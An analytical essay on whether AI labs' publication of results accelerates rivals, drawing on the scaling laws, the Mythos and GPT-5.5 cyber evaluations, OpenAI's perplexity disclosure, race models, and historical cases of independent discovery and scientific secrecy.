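The standard example of an attention hazard is a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. The journalist Alan Cullison found it on a computer he had bought in Kabul and described it in The Atlantic in 2004. Al-Zawahiri wrote that his side had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern that they were easy to make. Western officials' warnings, meant for their own public, had apparently also given al-Qaeda the idea.

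The memo is unusually good evidence, because people who act on a warning rarely record that they did. But it is one man's account, in a document urging his organisation to start a weapons programme, and he may have simplified the history to shame his colleagues for being slow. Al-Qaeda might well have become interested within a few years without any official warnings, because any militant group that followed the news would have heard about the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people.

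The third condition also failed. Al-Qaeda recruited people with scientific training but, as far as the public knows, never carried out a biological attack. The officials who called biological weapons simple seem to have been wrong, at least for a group like this. Their exaggeration therefore made the hazard worse, since an accurate account of the difficulties would have been less inviting.

A frontier lab is in nearly the opposite position. It has the money and skill to act on almost any news about AI, but it hardly needs a rival to tell it that more capable models are worth building. The memo shows that a warning can direct an adversary's attention, but not that it would have much effect on an adversary that was already looking.

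### The scaling laws of 2020

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and eight colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained many language models of different sizes and found that the prediction error, or loss, fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. When neither data nor computing power was holding a model back, the curve was roughly:

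loss = (constant / number of parameters)^0.076

Making a model ten times larger multiplied its loss by about 0.84. Similar formulas described the effects of more data and computing power. The trend held over several orders of magnitude with no sign of stopping, so a lab could estimate how well a much larger model would perform before paying to train it.

The paper's stated purpose was to understand how performance depends on scale and how best to use a given amount of computing power. It wasn't presented as safety research. But four of the ten researchers, including Kaplan and Dario Amodei, went on to co-found Anthropic, which has since cited the scaling laws as a reason to expect rapid progress and so to take safety seriously. Others could see the same results as a reason to invest in AI.

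OpenAI acted on it first. In May 2020 it announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest comparable model then public. Others followed over the next two years:

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 200 billion |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | 204 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion |
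| Megatron-Turing | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion |

Several of these models are very close to GPT-3 in size, which suggests imitation. It is harder to tell whether their developers were responding to the paper or to GPT-3 itself, which came out only four months later. A working model that can write an essay is more persuasive than a graph. By Karen Hao's account, GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into scaling, rather than the memo Geoffrey Irving had brought from OpenAI.

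In December 2017, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had already published curves very similar to the 2020 scaling laws, for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. Nobody responded by building a model a hundred times larger. Developers were already making bigger models in 2019 and early 2020, including one of 17 billion parameters at Microsoft, but in smaller steps. In Bostrom's terms, the scaling laws and GPT-3 were mainly an attention hazard, because they made rich companies take seriously an idea that had been public for two years.

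The detailed advice turned out to be partly wrong. Kaplan and his colleagues recommended that a lab with ten times more computing power make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann found that the model and the text should grow by about the same factor. They used about as much computation as Gopher had taken to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but less than a quarter of the text. The general idea had sped rivals up, but some of the details slowed them down, because those who followed the published advice spent two years building models that were too large for their data.

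This case is the best evidence, among the AI cases examined here, that published information sets rivals to work. Google and DeepMind had the means, hadn't yet committed, and changed course after OpenAI's results. It seems plausible that they would have been delayed by a year or so if OpenAI had kept both the paper and the model private, though nobody can check this. But OpenAI was reporting a promising way to make AI better, which gives competitors a much stronger incentive than news that a model has become good at something dangerous, unless the dangerous capability is also worth money.

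### Mythos and GPT-5.5

Hacking skills are both dangerous and valuable, because they can help someone break into a network or help a company secure one. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected companies. That month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also succeeded in three of ten.

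The dates make it extremely unlikely that OpenAI learned from Anthropic what was possible and then caught up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, at most 22 days after Anthropic's announcement. Training a large model takes months, and a lab then has to test it. In three weeks OpenAI could have added some training on security exercises, changed its safeguards or moved the release date, but it couldn't have built the underlying ability. Even if rumours about Mythos had reached OpenAI a month earlier, most of the work would already have been done.

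A common cause, general improvement in the models, is more likely. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI saw transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge as its base models got better at predicting text and code. If hacking skill comes with general ability, two labs that train models of similar quality will both get it at about the same time, whether or not either was looking for it. This is multiple discovery only in a loose sense, because neither lab needs a new idea about hacking.

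With three successes in ten attempts, a model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so Mythos may have been much stronger than GPT-5.5, or weaker, despite their matching scores. But both models could complete the attack at least sometimes, which is enough to show that OpenAI was not far behind.

If Anthropic had said nothing in April, OpenAI would still have released GPT-5.5 at about the same time, but network defenders would have had up to three weeks less warning. A company with a hundred unpatched servers could use that time for patching.

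We can't tell from GPT-5.5 whether the Mythos reports affected later models. A company that had given little thought to cybersecurity might have changed its plans after seeing how much attention Mythos received. To check, one could compare models whose training began after April with earlier ones and see whether their hacking skills improved faster than their general ability. An unusual jump at several companies would support Ellen. If hacking skills only kept pace with general ability, the reports probably made little difference.

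### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of how well each of the company's base models predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models didn't see in training. Frontier labs typically guard such measurements as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A base model has been through only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The measure, log-perplexity, is the same loss that the scaling laws describe.

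A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 37% on geometric average, assuming natural logarithms, which are usual here. A log-perplexity of 0.70 means about 50%. The table combines the published figures with this conversion.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
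| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An upgraded model | About 0.76 | 47% | A run of answers to open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Small gains in prediction came with large changes in what the models could do. Pachocki said it hadn't been obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he didn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. He also warned that AI systems might produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession, as soon as 2027.

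OpenAI published the figures despite their value to competitors because Pachocki wanted labs to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. He offered the figures as a first step.

They contain no training method, so they aren't much of a data hazard. Rivals can't easily compare themselves with OpenAI either, because they don't have the code it used as a test. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) describes a further difficulty, which is that labs divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two labs' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 104. If the first lab divides the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 180, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.58, so the second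 lab's model looks much better.

The trend is more useful to a rival than the individual scores. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and that the company's next internal model is better still. A competitor that had concluded from the flat years that pretraining was no longer worth much money now has a reason to reconsider. It also has a hint about the cause, since according to Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributed the steep gains of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

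At least one competitor, Microsoft, didn't need the disclosure to prompt it, because it was already investing heavily in pretraining and knew roughly where OpenAI stood. Five weeks earlier, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, told employees that the company had privately compared its new base model with OpenAI's models, including the one behind GPT-5.6. He said Microsoft's was better at predicting patterns in information and had taken a quarter of the computing power to train. *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed these remarks from Business Insider. Suleyman suggested that Microsoft had special access to information about OpenAI's models, which is plausible because it owns part of OpenAI and sells its models. Google and Anthropic have no such access, so they may have learned more from the disclosure, but they also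 have years of their own pretraining data to learn from.

Most of the public reactions Mowshowitz collected were favourable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thanked the company and added that it had shared "More than Anthropic did!" Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, was very glad of the disclosure and hoped other companies would follow. She called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits around. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of OpenAI's measurement method. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible, partly because OpenAI admits the sample of code was small. If the shape is an artefact, a rival that changed its plans because of the graph would have been misled.

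None of the four estimated how much the figures would speed up a competitor. Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for publishing "at a real cost to itself" and said that another METR employee, speaking personally, had confirmed this. But the remark he quotes only praises the data as valuable to the public. Even if publishing did hurt OpenAI, the world wouldn't necessarily be worse off. If Google gains a customer that OpenAI would have had, OpenAI loses business, but powerful AI doesn't arrive any sooner.

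The figures probably have little effect on the pace of AI, because they encourage well-funded competitors to do more of what they were already doing. Investors may be a more important audience, because they are more likely to have the money and still be undecided. A graph showing that pretraining is improving quickly again could persuade one of them to pay for another data centre.

### Knowing where rivals stand

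Pachocki's figures might also raise the risk without giving anyone a new idea. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman presented a model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, which is a matter of luck, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The winner is the team with the highest score:

score = capability − safety

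The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team that takes every precaution is perfectly safe but may lose to one that takes none. The model also includes a level of enmity between the teams. At the maximum, each team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Close races are the most dangerous. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity, and both know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. The weaker team can score at most 0.6, by taking no precautions. The stronger team can therefore raise its safety level to only 0.2 without risking defeat, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the capabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the stronger team could raise its safety level to 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20%.

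Now suppose that neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, but both know that each team's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both settle on a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither team would gain by lowering its safety level further. A team that lowered its level to 0.4 would win about 60% of the time instead of 50%, but its AI would be safe only 40% of the time, so its chance of a safe victory would fall from 25% to about 24%.

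The table below shows the calculated average chance of disaster for two such teams. In the second row, capability varies twice as much, so skill matters more in the race and skimping on safety matters less.

| Range of capability | Neither team knows anything | Each knows only its own capability | Both know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

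Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the danger increases when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. Teams without this information all behave like an average team, but a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut corners too.

However, a real lab always knows a good deal about its own models, so publishing its results moves the race from the third column to the fourth. That adds nothing in the first row and about 8 percentage points in the second. Most of the increase comes from what the teams know about themselves, which no publication policy can change. The model is therefore a weaker argument against disclosures like Pachocki's than its best-known conclusion suggests.

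The teams in the model also know the true range of their rivals' abilities. Real competitors can be badly wrong about this, and a lab that can't see what its rivals are able to do may assume the worst. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, and this belief was used to argue for building missiles faster. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few.

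### Limits that rivals could agree on

Most importantly, the model gives the teams no way to make an agreement. Two equally capable teams with full information and maximum enmity take no precautions, and disaster is certain. If both could promise to take every precaution, and each could check that the other had done so, each would have a 50% chance of a safe victory. Without a way to check, neither would keep the promise for long. American and Soviet negotiators could agree to limit missiles in 1972 partly because each country's satellites could count the other's launchers.

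The best defence of Pachocki's decision is that a limit on capability needs a measure that labs can compare, and somebody has to publish first. The potential gain is also much larger than the likely side effect. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how fast reasoning models whose weights anyone can download improve if the perplexity of their base models stays the same. Their scores on an index of many capability tests rose about 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did overall. If this result carries over to the frontier labs, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

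In the best case, a cap would stretch a year of progress into two. At the illustrative rate of 0.1 percentage points of risk per month, the extra twelve months would remove 1.2 points. If the disclosure sped up OpenAI's rivals by two weeks, it would have added about 0.05 points, so it would have been worth publishing if it raised the chance of such a cap by about four percentage points. That is a modest increase for a proposal that OpenAI's chief executive endorsed, but it isn't trivial, because every major competitor would have to agree to the cap.

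The proposal still doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki himself on the metric's weaknesses. Different labs use different test data, and perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It also leaves out the large gains models get from reasoning at length before they answer. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, so small improvements near that floor could hide large increases in intelligence.

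Zach Stein-Perlman raised stronger objections in a reply to Davidmanheim. He thought a lab could easily make its models' perplexity worse without losing any ability it cared about, and so stay within a limit while the models became more dangerous. He also thought that a limit on finished models would let labs keep accumulating better training methods, which someone could steal and use all at once. He preferred to cap computing power or require a delay before deployment. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most other measures, but agreed that a limit covering only pretraining would be inadequate, and preferred to stop all training until there were agreed rules.

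If labs can manipulate the measure so easily, publishing their scores won't give rivals much confidence that they are keeping to a limit. Outside inspectors could help by checking how each lab trained its models and calculated its scores. They could also reduce the side effect, because a lab could show its scores only to an inspector, who would tell the other labs just whether it had crossed the limit. A similar arrangement may already exist. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspects that an unredacted METR report on Anthropic contains equivalent perplexity scores but stresses that he has no private information about it.

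Confidential checks would have suited OpenAI's purpose less well at the start, because inspectors had no agreed measure to apply and a public graph lets outsiders such as Ord look for errors. Crawford and colleagues describe how similar openness helped in biology. In the early 1970s, a graduate student told other students that her laboratory might use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. The news reached another scientist, who reminded the student's supervisor that the virus caused tumours in small animals. The laboratory hadn't fully considered the danger until then. If the student had kept quiet to avoid giving anyone ideas, nobody outside the laboratory would have known to object.

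A lab can seek these benefits without publishing everything at once. OpenAI could have released its older models' scores, explained how it calculated them and proposed a common test, while showing its unreleased models' scores only to an inspector. Competitors could then have examined the measure without learning how far ahead the next model was. This would have been less striking, and might have put less pressure on Anthropic and Google to respond. Whether the newest figures were worth publishing therefore depends largely on whether those companies now publish their own.

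## How often and how soon ideas are found independently

Keeping a finding secret delays others only until they find it themselves. Merton thought that someone nearly always would, but under the waiting-time model this could take anywhere from weeks to years. Researchers have measured the wait in a few fields, and physicists and patent officials have sometimes imposed secrecy. In each case, it matters whether the second finder already knew that the result was possible, since knowing that alone can shorten the wait.

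### Races between structural biologists

The best measurements come from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They send each finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, an archive that dates every entry and keeps it hidden until they publish. Economists can therefore identify cases where a second team finished the same protein before the first team's structure became public, so neither could have copied the other's result. Hill and Stein (2025) studied about 1,600 such races in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* to find out what happens to the losers.

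The losing teams publish in top journals less often and receive 21% fewer citations. But Hill and Stein (2023) reported in an earlier draft that the losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. So once a team's work reaches the archive, it rarely goes unpublished, and the count of near-ties in this field should be fairly complete.

Near-ties are rare. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped* reports that when Hill and Stein asked scientists how likely a competitor was to scoop them, the average guess was 27%, but the true figure was 3%. At 3% per project, someone who completes 30 projects has a 60% chance of being scooped at least once. That is consistent with a 1974 survey in which the sociologist Warren Hagstrom found that nearly two-thirds of scientists had been scooped.

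The 3% can be turned into a rough waiting time. Every two-team race has one winner and one loser, so a team that finishes first also has about a 3% chance of a rival this close behind. Suppose that a structure stays hidden for six months and that rivals finish at a steady rate. Then:

rate = −ln(1 − 0.03) / 0.5 years ≈ 0.06 a year

Assuming a steady rate, the average wait for a second finder would be about 16 years, or 1.4 years if the chance of a close rival were 30%. That assumption is crude, because better microscopes and software made many proteins much easier to solve within a few years. Rivals who were only halfway when the first team published may also have given up, and they don't appear in the data. So the true wait for a typical protein is probably well under 16 years, but unlikely to be a few weeks.

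Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* models how scientists choose what to work on, and in that model the projects with the most scientific potential draw the most competitors. The archive also shows that teams in the most competitive races deposited their structures two months faster than teams working on less sought-after proteins. A training method worth billions of dollars would attract similar competition. But AI researchers can't choose from a list of undiscovered training methods the way biologists can choose from a list of unsolved proteins, so rivals are less likely to pursue the same one.

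The scientists overestimated the risk of being scooped by a factor of nine, in a field they knew well. An AI lab that publishes a capability advance because it assumes a competitor is about to do so may be making the same mistake.

### Ten thousand pairs of papers

Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, has looked for independent discoveries across biomedicine. When two papers report the same finding, later researchers tend to cite them together, inside the same brackets, so Bikard wrote an algorithm to find papers that are regularly cited this way. Clancy reports that it found 10,927 pairs in the biomedical database PubMed. The papers in a pair use similar language, came out close together, and often appear back to back in one issue of a journal, which is one way for editors to acknowledge a tie. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, Bikard wanted to revive the approach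 of Ogburn and Thomas, whose list had drawn heavy criticism for its imprecision about what counts as the same discovery.

The pairs show that independent discovery happens regularly, but they don't give a rate. They are a tiny share of the tens of millions of papers in PubMed, but the method can only detect a pair if people cite both papers often, and most papers get few citations. It also misses researchers who dropped a project after seeing somebody else's paper.

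A bigger problem for anyone deciding whether to publish is that every list of multiples leaves out the ideas nobody else found. If 50 of 1,000 discoveries had a second finder within a year and the other 950 would have waited decades for one, the list would contain only the 50, and the typical gap on it would be a few months. A researcher with a new idea can't tell from the list which group hers belongs to.

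The pairs are more useful for comparing what happens to the same discovery in different places. Bikard and Marx used them this way in *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry* and found that companies' inventors tend to overlook academic discoveries made far from where their industry concentrates its research. A frontier lab is located where its industry concentrates research, so its rivals are unlikely to overlook what it publishes. The lab's decision to withhold a finding should therefore delay them more than a distant university's would.

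### Fission and the physicists who kept quiet

Wartime secrecy comes closest to an experiment on withholding results, because some people kept their results private while others kept working on the same problem. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin, and physicists everywhere knew of it by the end of January. The obvious next question was whether a splitting nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others and so start a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris in February 1939, suggesting that they not publish the answer.

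By the middle of March, Joliot's team and two teams at Columbia University had all detected the extra neutrons. The Columbia teams asked their journal to hold their papers back. Joliot's team published its finding, declined to join the agreement, and in April published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was too high. Within days, German physicists wrote to their government about uranium, and officials in Berlin held a first meeting on it by the end of the month.

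The three teams were a few weeks apart at most, so Szilard's silence alone could have delayed the finding very little. But all three knew about fission and were answering a question it raised for any nuclear physicist. Their near-tie shows how quickly capable people take an obvious next step, but not how long fission itself would have stayed undiscovered if Hahn and Strassmann had said nothing.

Secrecy worked better once the war had begun. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. In the spring of 1940 Enrico Fermi found at Columbia that graphite absorbs very few, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg and found that it absorbed far too many, apparently because his sample was impure. If Fermi had published, Bothe would have had a reason to doubt his own result. The German programme settled on heavy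 water, which it had to get from a single plant in Norway.

Fermi's silence probably kept the Germans from learning for about a year that impurities were to blame. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked this out in 1941. Army officials knew of his finding but judged that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much, and in 1942 they also concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war. Those decisions account for most of the rest of the project's failure, so this case is weaker evidence that silence can stop a dangerous project than people often suggest.

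Secrecy did even less to hold back theory. In *Secrecy, Simultaneous Discovery, and the Theory of Nuclear Reactors* (1977), the historian Spencer Weart described how physicists in several countries separately developed the same basic theory while unable to read each other's work. The theory centers on counting neutrons, because the reaction keeps going if each one leads on average to at least one more fission. The physicists had read the same papers in 1939 and knew what they needed to calculate. Something similar happened with plutonium. In May 1940, Louis Turner at Princeton realized that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that might be used in a bomb, and he agreed to hold back his paper. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed a very similar idea to the German army in July.

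The United States nevertheless had a working reactor in December 1942, and Germany never had one. Both sides had the ideas, but only the United States committed the money, materials and engineers, and this gave it a much larger head start than secrecy did.

Silence can also be a signalling hazard. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so.

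### Eleven thousand secret patents

Fission is one famous case, and people chose to study it because of how it ended. The economist Daniel Gross has examined a much larger set of less dramatic cases. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep about 11,000 inventions secret, in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The inventors couldn't describe these inventions publicly or apply for patents abroad. The office lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

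Gross found that secrecy seems to have kept the technology out of public view. It also reduced later invention that built on the secret work, and made the inventions harder to commercialise. This is evidence against the strongest version of the replaceability argument, because secrecy would have made little difference to what came afterwards if other people had quickly found everything in those files.

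But Gross measured how much others built on an invention, rather than how often they reinvented it. An engineer might have reinvented a secret radio component in 1944 and built on his own version without ever citing the original. Losing follow-on work also has drawbacks as well as benefits, because a safety finding kept in a lab's private archive would lose follow-on work just as a dangerous one would.

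### o1, R1 and Kimi

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It said that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and that its results improved with more training and more time to think. It didn't publish the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Competitors therefore learned that such a model was possible and roughly which approach to try, but not how to build one.

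The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, on 20 November. It released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, the same day that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi k1.5. Both companies published papers describing very similar methods. They rewarded correct answers to problems whose answers could be checked, and had decided against more complex methods that score every step of an argument or search through a tree of possible arguments. On a hard school mathematics competition, R1 scored about 80% and Kimi k1.5 about 78%, close to the full version of o1.

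DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have found the recipe independently of each other, but not of OpenAI, since both knew about o1 and measured themselves against it. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on independently finding some of the core ideas behind o1. Such credit from a competitor is good evidence about the method, but finding a method is easier for someone who knows that one exists. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of having trained on answers from OpenAI's models, which would make the work even less independent.

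The four months from o1 to R1 could mislead in either direction. DeepSeek had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, using the algorithm it later used for R1, so it wasn't starting from nothing when o1 came out in September. It had also had an earlier hint, because in November 2023, 14 months before R1 came out, the press reported on a secret OpenAI project that could solve mathematical problems.

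The o1 case measures the value of hiding a method after revealing the result. OpenAI kept its recipe secret, and an equivalent one was public about four months later. If OpenAI had also kept o1 itself secret, the other labs would presumably have taken longer, but nobody can say how much longer, because every lab that might have found the idea unprompted heard about o1 on the same day.

### Two proofs in one day

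On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had made in 1979, and OpenAI published its own proof a few hours later. 每日经济新闻's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026) puts the gap at about four hours, citing a Chinese science newspaper, while Xataka's *La IA ha encontrado nuevas pistas para uno de los grandes problemas* puts it at six.

The conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant of a large grid. Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size, n. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the number of steps that each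 company claims to have shown is necessary:

Anthropic: at least exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

OpenAI: at least exp(c × (log n)^(5/4))

Here c is a positive constant, which may differ between the two results. Anthropic's result is stronger because 4/3 is larger than 5/4. Both companies supplied versions of their proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic nevertheless stated in its documentation that "No human mathematician has checked the proof", according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

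Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls the proofs independent but doesn't explain why. The timing supports the claim, because a few hours is very little time to read a 70-page paper, devise a variation and translate it into machine-checkable form, even with many AI agents at work. A company copying a rival's proof is also unlikely to have ended up with a weaker result. On the other hand, Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar, from what little he understood so far, and OpenAI could have heard a rumour beforehand. But two companies with models of similar strength could also have arrived at similar techniques from the same published mathematics.

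OpenAI therefore probably had most or all of its proof before Anthropic published, and the announcement probably affected only when OpenAI released it. If so, the gap of a few hours is almost no evidence of when either company found its proof. OpenAI might have had its version for a month or finished it that morning.

The Riemann hypothesis is a clearer example of an announcement creating a tie. On the day Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced his proof, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete one. He had worked on it for almost 12 years, without AI and with a completely different approach, according to a press report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. He said the paper was in no state to submit. Landymore (2026) writes in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic's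 announcement forced him to release it early. The release dates alone show a gap of zero days, but without the announcement Masullo might have taken months or years to finish.

Second finders also drop out of the record quickly. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), an explanation by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow published the day after the two proofs, discusses Anthropic's proof but doesn't mention OpenAI's. So the record can make some discoveries look closer to simultaneous than they were and can omit other ties.

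Ties are also likely in mathematics. Valiant's conjecture had been a famous open problem for 47 years, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been posing open problems to its models. Two companies that put the same questions to similarly capable models will often get answers at about the same time. The same common cause probably explains the matching hacking scores of Mythos and GPT-5.5. This explanation applies less well to ideas that begin with someone noticing a question nobody had asked.

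### Why catching up is a different thing

Researchers regularly estimate how quickly AI developers catch up with each other. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, has found that a competitor matches the top model in a median of about seven weeks. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

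A company can match a leader's score without finding the same idea, for example by buying more chips or better data. It can also take the idea from a paper, a new employee, or the answers of the model it is trying to match. It hasn't discovered anything independently in any of these cases, and it might have needed much longer without the leader's work. So the figures above don't prove that many people find the same idea at nearly the same time, although defenders of publication could cite them as proof.

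Conversely, a competitor may have the idea but need months to buy the chips and train the model. Germany, similarly, knew the theory of reactors but did not have one.

Release schedules also affect the figures. Suppose two equally good labs each release a model every 14 weeks, with their schedules offset by seven weeks. Each release takes the lead until the other lab's next one, so an index shows a catch-up time of seven weeks, even though the two labs' unreleased work is always equally advanced.

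Even so, the seven-week figure is useful evidence about the top few labs. They publish little about their methods, so they mostly learn from one another's releases what is possible. If they keep catching up this quickly, most of the general advances behind their scores are probably within reach of several labs at once. The figure is very weak evidence about how soon another lab would find a single unusual idea.

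### How much time silence could buy

How long the first finder's silence would have delayed each result depends on whether the second finder used the first one's announcement. If so, the delay would have been at least as long as the gap, and probably longer. If the second finder already had the result, the delay would have lasted only until that person or company chose to publish.

| Case | Observed gap | Had the second finder heard of the first result? | Likely wait under silence |
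|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons from fission, 1939 | Weeks at most | No, but fission itself was public | Weeks |
| Plutonium for a bomb, 1940 | About two months | Probably not | A few months |
| Good graphite, 1940–41 | About a year | No | About a year |
| Method behind o1, 2024–25 | Four months | Yes | More than four months |
| VP ≠ VNP, 2026 | 4–6 hours | Only at the end, if at all | Unknown, perhaps days or weeks |

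These cases include only ideas that somebody found again, so they are biased towards short waits between discoveries. The protein cases have the opposite bias, because most of those discoveries had no close rival.

If one lab keeps quiet about a general advance that several frontier labs are pursuing, it probably delays the others by about seven weeks. At the illustrative rate of 0.1 percentage points of risk per month, that delay is worth about 0.16 points. For a new method on the scale of o1, kept entirely secret, four months is closer to the minimum delay and a year or more seems possible, which would be worth 0.4 to 1.2 points or more. An idea that only one or two groups are looking for could stay hidden for years.

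Each of these delays applies to a single idea, and it postpones powerful AI by the same amount only if that idea has no substitute. If a lab hides a method that makes training 20% cheaper, a competitor can spend 20% to 25% more and lose hardly any time, but if the lab hides the only known way to make models reason, everyone else may have to wait until someone rediscovers it.

Withholding a result delays its publication longer when more labs do it. If five labs would reach the result seven weeks apart, the delay is seven weeks when only the first withholds it and 28 weeks when the first four do. Developers of open models could shorten that delay, because they are four months behind and might publish their method when they reach the result, after about 17 weeks. But their current lag depends partly on what they learn from the closed labs' products, so the delay could exceed 17 weeks if those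 labs withheld their models as well as their methods.
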